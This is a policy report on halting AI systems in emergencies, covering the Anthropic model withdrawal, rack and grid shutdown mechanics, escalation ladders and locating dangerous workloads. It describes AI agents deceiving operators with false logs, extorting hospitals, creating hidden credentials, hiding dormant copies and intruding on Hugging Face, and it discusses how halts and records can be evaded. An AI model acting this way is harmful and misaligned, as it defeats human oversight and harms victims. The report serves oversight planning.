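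Much of the traffic also comes from software rather than from a person logging in. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that companies build models into internal tools, automated agents and other systems that send requests on their own. When a bank employee types a question into the bank's software, the request to the model carries the bank's API key, whoever the employee is. To comply narrowly, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check the nationality of their staff and control access inside their own systems.

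Separating the models was easier. Amazon's cloud service told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the two models for all users in all regions, and that every other model, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice.

The government may not have wanted a narrow halt in the first place. According to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the directive that evening, realised that it would in effect force the models offline, and called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the halt was broad by intent, not because of poor records. Officials had asked for a complete withdrawal earlier in the day, and an order about foreign nationals achieved it. The government has not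 published the directive or stated its legal basis, as Perez notes, so outsiders cannot compare its wording with what officials say they intended.

#### What each side argued

The government argued that hostile users could jailbreak the public model and reach the cyberattack abilities of Mythos. Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also reported a separate White House grievance, that Anthropic had earlier given a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had revoked that access and had not refused to deal with the jailbreak.

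Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It objected to using such findings as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Its later tests supported the technical part of its case. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one instance Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

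The company ran these tests itself, but the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. But a US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention.

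#### The return in stages

Access to the models was restored more selectively than it was withdrawn. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The company then began setting up access for the approved organisations, a spokesperson told Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

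An approved list is much easier to enforce than a ban on a group. Anthropic only had to recognise about 100 named organisations and could leave everyone else locked out, whereas the ban had required it to determine every user's nationality. If the government had prepared such a list, it could have used it on 12 June to spare important customers.

On 30 June, it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after more than 18 days offline. Some earlier users of Mythos 5 still had no access, and Anthropic was negotiating with the government about them.

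By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to the company, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8. This is a far narrower halt than withdrawing a model, since it stops single requests and supplies a fallback, but Anthropic concedes that the classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

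The two sides disagree about how necessary the change was. The official who spoke to Axios said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the government's AI testing body) and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Anthropic reports that researchers from the Center examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

#### What customers lost

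The best-documented effects are on software that called Fable 5 automatically. The web-hosting company Netlify, which passes its customers' requests on to AI models, announced on 13 June that requests for Fable 5 were failing. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), which reproduces the notice, shows that Netlify marked the incident resolved two days later, more than two weeks before the model returned. Status notices may therefore understate how long customers went without a service.

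Some firms had a fallback. Cosmic, which makes software for managing website content, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that some of its customers' agents moved automatically to Opus 4.8. They stayed on that model after Fable 5 returned, unless the customer switched them back. Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses might have to review a substitute model before using it, to comply with contracts, data rules or industry regulations. Such a review could delay a hospital or a bank even when another model was immediately available.

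Security specialists complained that the halt, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, had also taken away a tool for preventing them. Mythos 5 had gone to organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the halt, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

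There is less evidence of harm to essential services. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, but it does not name a hospital or describe any effect on patients. *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) gives a reported figure of more than 300,000 business customers for Anthropic, but this total includes firms that used only its other models, so it is not a count of those affected.

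The damage was probably smaller than a similar halt would cause now. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Most customers could return to what they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year, or all of a company's models, would leave customers with fewer alternatives.

The case is also a limited guide to halting accelerators. Anthropic stopped two models and left its hardware free to run the others, so nobody had to work out which chips to switch off or what else was running on them. The company objected but obeyed, and it controlled every route to the models, directly or through a few cloud partners. The government feared that people would misuse the models. No AI system had escaped its developer's control, copied itself to other servers or tried to keep running after the order.

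## Halting a cluster or a building, and restarting it

An operator that no longer trusted its own software might have to switch off hardware instead of withdrawing a model. Accelerators in a data centre share power supplies, cooling and networks, so the operator could not always switch off one chip without stopping others.

### Equipment that stops together

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a current example, is a rack of 72 accelerators that needs up to 142 kilowatts. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, it holds 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators and two ordinary processors. Nine more trays hold switches that link every accelerator to every other, so all 72 can work as one unit. If the imagined site used these racks instead of eight-accelerator servers, its 8,000 accelerators would fill about 111 of them and draw roughly 16 megawatts, not counting the building's cooling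 plant.

The trays in a rack share almost everything else. NVIDIA's *Hardware* describes the closely related GB200 rack, where a metal conductor called a bus bar carries power to every tray and shared pipes carry coolant up and down. Two small network switches connect the trays' controllers to a management network. The operator uses this network to turn trays on and off, even when their main processors aren't running.

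Nvidia's procedure for coolant leaks is already an emergency stop that can shut down different amounts of hardware. A leak can ruin electronics, so the software cuts the power without waiting for a person. The table is based on Nvidia's listed responses. The accelerator counts come from the rack layout, and the row of eight racks is an assumption.

| Where the leak is | What shuts off | Accelerators stopped |
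|---|---|---|
| A compute tray | That tray, when a timer runs out | 4 |
| A switch tray | That switch tray | None, but all 72 lose a ninth of their links |
| Elsewhere in a rack | Power to the rack, then its coolant valves | 72 |
| A row of racks | Power to every rack in the row, and the row's cooling unit | 576 |

An operator could use the same controls to stop a dangerous AI system. The operator would switch off two trays to stop a replica that runs on eight accelerators. Opening the rack's circuit breakers would stop up to nine such replicas, whoever they belonged to. A very large model may need the whole rack for one replica, in which case switching off a single tray would probably stop it.

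Data centres have spare equipment so that a fault doesn't stop work, but this also makes a deliberate halt harder. The GB200 rack uses about 120 kilowatts and has eight power units of 33 kilowatts each. Any four can supply 132 kilowatts, so the rack would keep running if an engineer switched off the other four.

Disconnecting the management network would leave the accelerators running and the operator without remote control over them. In the GB300 rack, the management switches also take their power from the bus bar, so if someone cuts that power, nobody can turn the trays back on remotely until it returns.

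### Training runs stall, hosted models carry on

In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, each accelerator uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change. All the accelerators then combine their results before any starts the next step. If a server stops, the rest cannot finish the step, and they wait until the software times out and ends the job. Stopping eight of the 2,000 accelerators in the imagined site's first cluster would therefore normally stall the other 1,992.

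The stall may not last, because developers keep spare servers to replace ones that break. An operator who wanted the run to stay stopped would also have to end the job or halt more servers than the developer could replace.

Halting some of a hosted model's replicas may not slow it. Suppose a dangerous model has 50 replicas, each working at 60 per cent of capacity. If the operator halted 20 of them, the other 30 could take over all the work, and the model would do as much harm as before. If investigators had identified 30 replicas, or 60 per cent of the total, and the operator halted those, the remaining 20 could still do two-thirds of the original work by running at full capacity.

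Training in a cluster can also be stopped while its hosted models keep running, because training needs far faster connections than sending small amounts of text to and from a chatbot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore suggests limiting the network connections between groups of chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry a model's answers but not the updates that a large training run needs.

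Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and without seeing anyone's code. At the imagined site, it would stop the training run in the first cluster and leave the chatbot in the second running. However, they expect new training methods to work over slower connections, and separate data centres to act increasingly as one. A limit that stops a training run this year might only slow one in a few years. Such a limit would also not stop a dangerous model that is already answering requests.

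### Unplugging chosen servers or the whole building

The simplest physical halt is to unplug the hardware. Scher and Thiergart distinguish unplugging a whole data centre from unplugging particular chips or servers, and warn that a site may also house computing unrelated to AI, which would stop if the whole site were unplugged. Unplugging only selected servers avoids this, but someone has to know which ones to unplug and be able to reach them.

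Sites that mix AI chips with other computers may be common. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect only a small fraction to contain AI chips. They also think it would be easy to hide AI chips among other computers. They suggest gathering AI chips in a small number of data centres, which could still serve many owners, to make monitoring easier. This would also help with halting, because a building full of AI chips has fewer payroll systems and hospital databases to shut down by accident. But it would put more of a hospital's AI work in the same building as the dangerous system.

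Someone must also make sure that an unplugged server stays unplugged. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require countries to power off AI hardware if inspectors could not establish that nobody was using it for prohibited work. It would also require continual checks, by inspectors on site or another approved method, that the hardware remained off. Checking a few racks in a busy building means monitoring those racks directly, because an electricity meter at the edge of the site would still register the power drawn by the rest of the building.

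### The escalation ladder

In October 2026, Colgan and colleagues at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab set out six ways to stop an AI system that has escaped control, in the order people should try them.

| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
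| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or is compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and site owners | They miss one connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

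Colgan and colleagues recommend considering a grid power cut only if the earlier steps have failed, because it is the least precise and most costly response. Those steps might fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has taken over the developer's credentials and monitoring, or because the people in charge don't agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

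These failures could easily happen together. A capable AI system might persuade or deceive the people who would order the halt, or tamper with the computers that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues therefore warn against treating a simultaneous failure of the earlier steps as bad luck. An official who assumed the steps were independent would overestimate the chance that at least one would work.

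Their example is a medium-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer of the original model cannot control or shut down the adapted version. The system has also created so many credentials that nobody has a full list of the ones to cancel.

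Cutting the power looks most attractive in a case like this, where the danger is moderate and the hardware is in a known place. Colgan and colleagues think it would probably not work if the system could copy itself to other computers faster than officials could find it and issue an order.

#### Backup power

Even at a known site, cutting the grid connection may not stop the computers. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains how data centres keep running when grid power fails. An uninterruptible power supply takes over instantly, usually from batteries. The batteries last long enough to start a generator, which then powers the building for as long as it has fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept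 data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

A utility acting alone could therefore delay a halt by hours without stopping any replicas. The operator can halt the racks faster by opening the breakers between them and the backup system. Some data centres instead put small batteries inside the racks, and those racks would keep running briefly after their breakers opened.

### What a sudden halt does to the grid

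Generators have to match what customers use from second to second. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators briefly produce too much and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 cycles a second (50 in Europe). Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, says such jumps can damage equipment or set off further disturbances. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power station, but much less for that of big customers.

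On 10 July 2024, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia. A device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line at about 7 p.m. The line's automatic controls tried several times to restore it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting no more than 66 milliseconds. NERC found that the data centres' own controls, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected all of the lost demand and moved it to backup power.

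Most of the buildings that disconnected had controls that counted voltage dips. These controls typically switched a building to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until someone switched it back by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 cycles a second and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and grid operators had to switch off some equipment to lower it. NERC concluded that neither rise had threatened reliability, but that a larger loss of demand might.

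Another loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025. The biggest so far came on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power, which raised the voltage and caused a second group, using 1,099 megawatts, to leave the grid. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 per cent of demand on its system. It restored the balance within nine minutes, and the rules allow 30.

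The second group of data centres left the grid because their neighbours had, so a deliberate shutdown of one large campus could also push other data centres onto backup power. Their computers should keep working, but they would depend on their generators.

In all these events the computers mostly kept running. Disconnecting a dangerous data centre from the grid could therefore disturb the grid immediately and still leave the AI system running on diesel.

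#### How large a halt would have to be

Halting one ordinary building would hardly affect the grid. The imagined site draws about 16 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of the load the grid lost in July 2024. The concern is halting many sites in one region, or every chip under a licensing scheme. A million accelerators draw about 2,000 megawatts if each uses as much power as a GB300.

The speed of a drop in demand matters as much as its size. Suppose those million accelerators were all in one region and the licensing service failed. If they had 24-hour licences that expired at evenly spread times, demand would fall by about 80 megawatts an hour, which grid operators could easily follow. With one-minute licences, it would fall by all 2,000 megawatts within a minute. The actual fall would be smaller because idle chips still draw some power. Short licences make a selective halt faster, but they would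 also make an accidental halt more disruptive to the grid.

#### New rules for data centres

Regulators have begun to require data centres to stay connected through minor disturbances. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that NERC issued an alert in May 2026 with seven actions for grid companies because the changes in demand happened within seconds and left operators almost no time to respond. Morgan Lewis' *NERC alert moves data centers from emerging risks to planning obligations* (2026) notes that the actions are not compulsory and that companies face no penalties for ignoring them.

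Texas introduced binding rules in August, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US power grid, has ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. The standards would apply to computing sites that use 50 megawatts or more and connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposal would require large data centres to tolerate brief changes in voltage and frequency from January 2027. Existing sites would have an extra year to comply.

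These rules should prevent accidental disconnections, but they are not designed for a deliberate halt. PJM (2026) also plans to develop limits on how fast large data centres may change their demand. Without an exception for emergencies, those limits could slow the halt of a large site.

Controlled shutdowns may become easier for commercial reasons. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that data centres could get faster grid connections by agreeing to reduce their demand on request. A site that can reduce its demand smoothly when the grid is short of power could do the same in an AI emergency.

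### The work a halt destroys

A training run keeps its latest progress in the accelerators' memory, which loses its contents when the power is cut. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and everything else they need to resume training. NVIDIA offers software that saves checkpoints while training continues. After a sudden halt, the developer loses any progress made since the last complete checkpoint.

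Suppose that the first cluster's 2,000 accelerators are training a harmless model, and that the operator halts them because of a false alarm. Suppose also, for illustration, that the developer saves a checkpoint every hour and that restarting takes two hours. The halt then destroys half an hour of work on average, in addition to the time spent halted and restarting. If N is the number of accelerators, H the length of the halt in hours, C the hours between checkpoints and R the hours needed to restart, the average loss in accelerator-hours is N × (H + C/2 + R).

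| Length of halt | Idle time during the halt | Lost work | Restart | Total accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 333 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,333 |
| 6 hours | 12,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 17,000 |
| 3 days | 144,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 149,000 |

Most of the accelerator time lost to a ten-minute halt is lost during the restart. An operator that halts the cluster at every suspicious signal would lose about 5,000 accelerator-hours each time, however quickly it recognised a false alarm.

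Giving the developer time to save a checkpoint first would avoid the 1,000 accelerator-hours of lost work. That is 19 per cent of the total loss from the ten-minute halt but only 6 per cent of the loss from the six-hour one. Avoiding that loss is a poor reason to leave a dangerous system running for several more minutes. The case for waiting is stronger if the developer saves only once a day, because a sudden halt would then destroy 24,000 accelerator-hours of work on average.

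The authorities might want to keep a dangerous model's checkpoint as evidence, but they would then have to guard it, because it is a copy of the model. Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments in the survey gives a complete account of what to preserve after a halt.

A hosted model loses much less. Its weights don't change while it answers requests, so the operator can load them again from storage. Users lose the answers that were in progress, and an agent may lose its place in a long task.

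A power cut can also leave a file incomplete if a program is writing it at the time, which is why developers often keep more than one checkpoint. Damage to the chips is less likely if the operator cuts the power before the coolant, because chips at full load heat up quickly without coolant. Nvidia's procedure for a leaking rack follows this order, cutting the power before closing the coolant valves. Shutting down a row's cooling unit to force its accelerators to stop would reverse the order and rely on the chips' built-in protection against overheating.

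### Restarting in order

Turning the power back on does not bring everything back at once. NVIDIA's *System Control and Configuration* gives this order for the company's racks:

1. The power units and management switches come on, along with the software that manages the links between accelerators.
2. The switch trays start and set up those links.
3. The compute trays start. Each checks over the network for updates to its operating system and installs any it finds.
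4. The compute trays connect to the switch trays, to storage and to one another.

If the compute trays start before the switch trays, they may fail to communicate and need a second restart.

Workloads then need permission to run. Accelerators with Petrie's embedded off-switch would start with no allowance and wait for new licences, and encrypted models would wait for their keys. A circular dependency could hold up the whole site. If the server that issues the keys is in the halted building, and it and another server there each need a key from the other, neither can start. Operators can avoid this by keeping such services elsewhere or by giving them a way to start on their own.

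Halting every accelerator in a building is less disruptive than halting the whole building. Nvidia's design for large companies includes 12 management servers that contain no accelerators. If these servers and the storage stay on, the operator can still see what has stopped and restart the racks remotely. If they go down too, engineers have to restore them before restarting any racks.

The grid also limits how quickly data centres can restart. NERC warns that a large block of demand can upset the balance of supply and demand when it reconnects, as well as when it disconnects. It advises grid companies to agree in advance with large customers how fast they may reconnect. If many data centres in a region were halted, they would have to come back in stages, even if all of them were ready at once.

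### Shutting down in sequence

Other industries already have step-by-step shutdown procedures. Perez contrasts an escalator, which stops at the press of a single button, with a process plant, where operators must shut equipment down in sequence. In a chemical plant, for instance, a reaction may keep producing heat after its ingredients stop flowing. The operators have to keep the cooling pumps running until the reaction dies down, because cutting all the power at once could cause the accident they were trying to prevent.

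An abrupt stop does less damage to a data centre, because an accelerator stops producing heat as soon as it loses power. Most of the harm falls on data, the grid and the people using the computers. Shutting down in stages would still help. The operator could first cut the dangerous system's network connections, which takes effect at once and hardly changes electricity demand. It could then end the system's jobs and switch off its racks a few at a time, leaving storage, cooling and management servers running.

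A shutdown sequence also takes time, and an AI system that had reached the management network might use that time to interfere. An official who suspected this would have good reason to skip the later steps and cut power to the racks immediately, accepting the lost work. The operator can make that choice quickly only if it has already worked out which breakers to open and what depends on them.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez points out that legislators rarely specify what counts as a safe state. Only seven of the forty instruments contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a halt or when operation may resume.

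## Finding the target, and how uncertainty widens the halt

An operator can end one job or switch off two trays only after someone has worked out where the dangerous system is running. An official who doesn't know the location has to widen the halt until it probably includes the right chips. Feldgoise and colleagues advise whoever issues the order to find out where the incident originates, who owns the means of stopping it and how to reach that owner. For accelerators, this requires five facts, which usually come from different companies' records.

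| What the official needs to know | Where the answer usually comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI system is responsible | The developer's monitoring and the victims' logs | The system writes false logs or acts through other people's accounts |
| Which chips run it | The operator's job scheduler | The scheduler lists jobs but not what they are doing |
| Whose account it uses | Billing and customer records | Someone has stolen or shared the account |
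| Whether copies run elsewhere | Network traffic and other operators' records | An idle copy sends no traffic |
| Who can stop it | Contracts and chip inventories | The owner has resold or moved the chips |

### Records that are missing or false

The job scheduler is the best place to start, because it lists each job, the account that started it and the servers it is using. When many jobs share a login, a log entry under that login does not by itself show which job made it. In a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI says that many of its research workloads used the same credential for an internal software service. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads in early July 2026.

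Billing records identify the person or firm that pays, which may know nothing about the danger. In the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the cyber agent that gives its own firm false logs also creates its extra credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so each credential appears to belong to a legitimate customer.

Suppose an official calls that firm. The staff check their logs, see nothing unusual and honestly report that the agent is behaving. The accounts department confirms the bills are in order. The developer of the original model can say only who holds the licence. The only contrary evidence comes from the victims, who can see the attacks but not the machines behind them. To settle the matter, the official would need a record the agent could not alter, perhaps the data centre's own measurements of electricity and network traffic. These measurements might show that the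 firm's servers were much busier than its logs indicated, but not what the servers were doing.

Network traffic can point to the wrong owner. In its public statement on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services, one of them as a relay for outgoing traffic. An official who halted the apparent source of such traffic could stop an uninvolved customer's work and leave the agents running.

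### What a chip inventory can show

Barnett and colleagues point out that authorities must know where AI chips are before they can inspect or disable them. Sales records are unreliable once chips change hands. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, traced restricted Nvidia chips that still reach China through intermediaries in South-East Asia and through complicated corporate ownership.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. In mid-November 2026, Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. A trade association that includes Nvidia had called the tracking "potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's account that Nvidia's representatives privately said they could do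 it.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one option, in which a server at a known location pings a chip and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but a circle of that size can contain hundreds of data centres.

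Inspectors can identify the building and count the chips. CSET found pings more cost-effective than inspections and suggests supplementing them with a small number of inspections. The bill would allow periodic audits, but Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before an expected visit. Random visits would make this harder. An inspector at the right rack would still need the operator's records to know whose work the chips were running.

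### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

Governments would depend heavily on private companies for all this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at RAND, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. They also noted that the government would need the owners and operators of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. About a week of game time passed before they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

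The real intrusion at Hugging Face took about as long to trace. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. By the time Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether the model was a commercial service or one that anyone could download.

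OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, but nothing yet connected that activity to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

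An official who wanted to halt the responsible accelerators on 16 July would therefore have had almost nothing to narrow the search. A broad halt might also have slowed the investigation, because Hugging Face used an AI model on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face could stop the intrusion without knowing its source because it controlled the machines under attack. That protected Hugging Face but did not stop agents in OpenAI's tests, which were still gaining access to OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July.

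OpenAI's halt grew wider over the following days. It first stopped the cybersecurity test runs in progress. On 20 July it blocked that test entirely and temporarily cut off outside network access for every workload in the research environment. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the same family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model involved and models derived from it. OpenAI had full access to its records, yet it halted far more than the runs that had attacked Hugging Face.

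### Searching ten clusters

Suppose investigators know that one copy of a dangerous model is running in one of ten clusters, each with 10,000 accelerators. They put the chance that it is in cluster A at 60 per cent, in B at 20 per cent and in C at 10 per cent. The other seven clusters share the last 10 per cent equally, at about 1.4 per cent each. A halt either stops the copy or misses it, so coverage here means the probability of stopping it.

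| Clusters halted | Accelerators stopped | Coverage | Accelerators stopped for each percentage point added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 60% | 167 |
| A and B | 20,000 | 80% | 500 |
| A, B and C | 30,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Any nine that include A, B and C | 90,000 | 98.6% | 7,000 |
| All ten | 100,000 | 100% | 7,000 |

An official who will accept 90 per cent can leave seven of the ten clusters running, but one who insists on 99 per cent must halt all ten, because halting nine would fall just short.

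Halting the clusters one at a time, starting with the likeliest, would usually stop far fewer chips. If the operator can tell after each halt whether the model has stopped, it will halt two clusters on average:

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 2

(The 7 is the average position of the seven unlikely clusters, which come fourth to tenth in the search.) But if each check takes 30 minutes, the model keeps running for 30 minutes on average and four and a half hours at worst, and it might copy itself to another cluster meanwhile. The checks could also be wrong. A model in cluster B that went quiet when the operator halted A would appear to have been in A.

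Several copies are harder to stop than one. Suppose there are three, and the halt has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each. If those chances are independent, the chance of stopping all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping all three, the halt would need a 99.7 per cent chance of stopping each one.

The chances may not be independent. If the locations of all three copies come from the same log, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the probability of stopping all three could be as high as 90 per cent. It cannot be lower than 70 per cent, because with a 10 per cent chance of missing each copy, the chance of missing at least one is at most 30 per cent.

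These figures also assume that investigators know how many copies exist. OpenAI found and shut down another version of a model from the same family on 29 July, six days after staff had reported all such workloads stopped. That version had carried little traffic, which may be why staff missed it. A hostile system might hide copies deliberately. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that even a contained system might have left dormant copies on other devices, ready to restart when the restrictions end.

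Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework but argues that a response should still work when both are poor. In the ten-cluster example, a response could work under those conditions, but only by halting everything.

### Whether better inventories would make broad halts unnecessary

A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article for the financial technology industry, calls for inventories of AI systems, maps of what depends on them and ways to isolate one workload from the rest. Without these, it argues, the authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling services far beyond the incident. Even good records might not remove the need for a broad halt in every case.

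In many cases, good records would let an operator halt far fewer accelerators. If reliable scheduler records show the model on eight accelerators in cluster A, the operator can stop those eight and leave the other 9,992 running.

Better records would help much less if the official wanted near-certainty. Suppose they raise the probability that the model is in cluster A from 60 to 95 per cent. The other 5 per cent is the chance that the records are wrong and the model is in one of the other nine clusters, each equally likely. Halting A alone would then give a 95 per cent chance of stopping the model. But a 99 per cent chance would still require halting nine of the ten clusters, only one fewer than before. Halting A alone would be enough only if the chance of an error fell to 1 per cent.

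A second, independent source would reduce that chance, but more detail in the same record would not if the dangerous system can alter the record. If two records each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, both will be wrong in one case in 400. After the July incident, OpenAI recommended overlapping, independent security controls, so that a group of agents would have to defeat all of them at once. The same reasoning supports comparing the scheduler's list with readings from meters and network equipment that the scheduler's administrators cannot change.

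An operator's inventory covers only its own chips. If a model has copied itself to another company's servers or to smuggled chips, even a perfect list of the first company's workloads won't locate those copies. Responders may also find the source of a problem and not halt it. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious internal activity to the same kind of cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

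Better inventories would therefore make broad halts rarer, mainly when the operator cooperates and the system has not tampered with the records. They would help least against a system that deceives its operator and spreads, which is the kind officials would most want to be sure of stopping.

### What workload-level records would cost

A useful record would list, for every accelerator, which job is running, which account started it, and a fingerprint of the software. Storing this would be cheap. If the operator made one 200-byte entry per chip every minute, 100,000 accelerators would produce about 29 gigabytes a day. Petrie and Aarne's record of every operation would produce that much in about half a minute. Protecting the records from tampering and having someone available at night who could interpret them would probably cost more than storage.

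Privacy is a more serious objection. A list of jobs could reveal when a company had begun a large training run, or how much a bank relied on a particular model. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would not reveal such things, because a ping shows only a chip's approximate region and not the model or data on it. Pings are easier to accept for that reason, but they can't be used to pick out one workload.

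The Fund adds that chip operators already track each GPU's power use and temperature, among other things. Much of the necessary information may therefore already exist, and the dispute is about who else should see it. Even location tracking has met resistance. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade association ITI argues that a mandate would raise doubts about the security, reliability and privacy of American technology and push foreign customers towards other suppliers. A mandate to report workloads would presumably strengthen that objection.

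As a compromise, operators could keep the records themselves and release only the entries that concern a suspected system. The authority would then have to request those entries during the emergency and wait for them. It would also have to trust the operator's copy, unless the operator had regularly sent a sealed duplicate to someone else.

Current bills would not provide such records soon. The Chip Security Act would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose its location requirement. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large AI companies to be able to suspend a particular "account, user, or use pattern". After an emergency order, a company would also have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of its activity. But the bill does not explicitly require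 companies to keep a list of where copies are running.

It would also give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is far too slow to guide an emergency halt. It would initially apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, so the medium-sized firm in the Brown scenario would probably be exempt.

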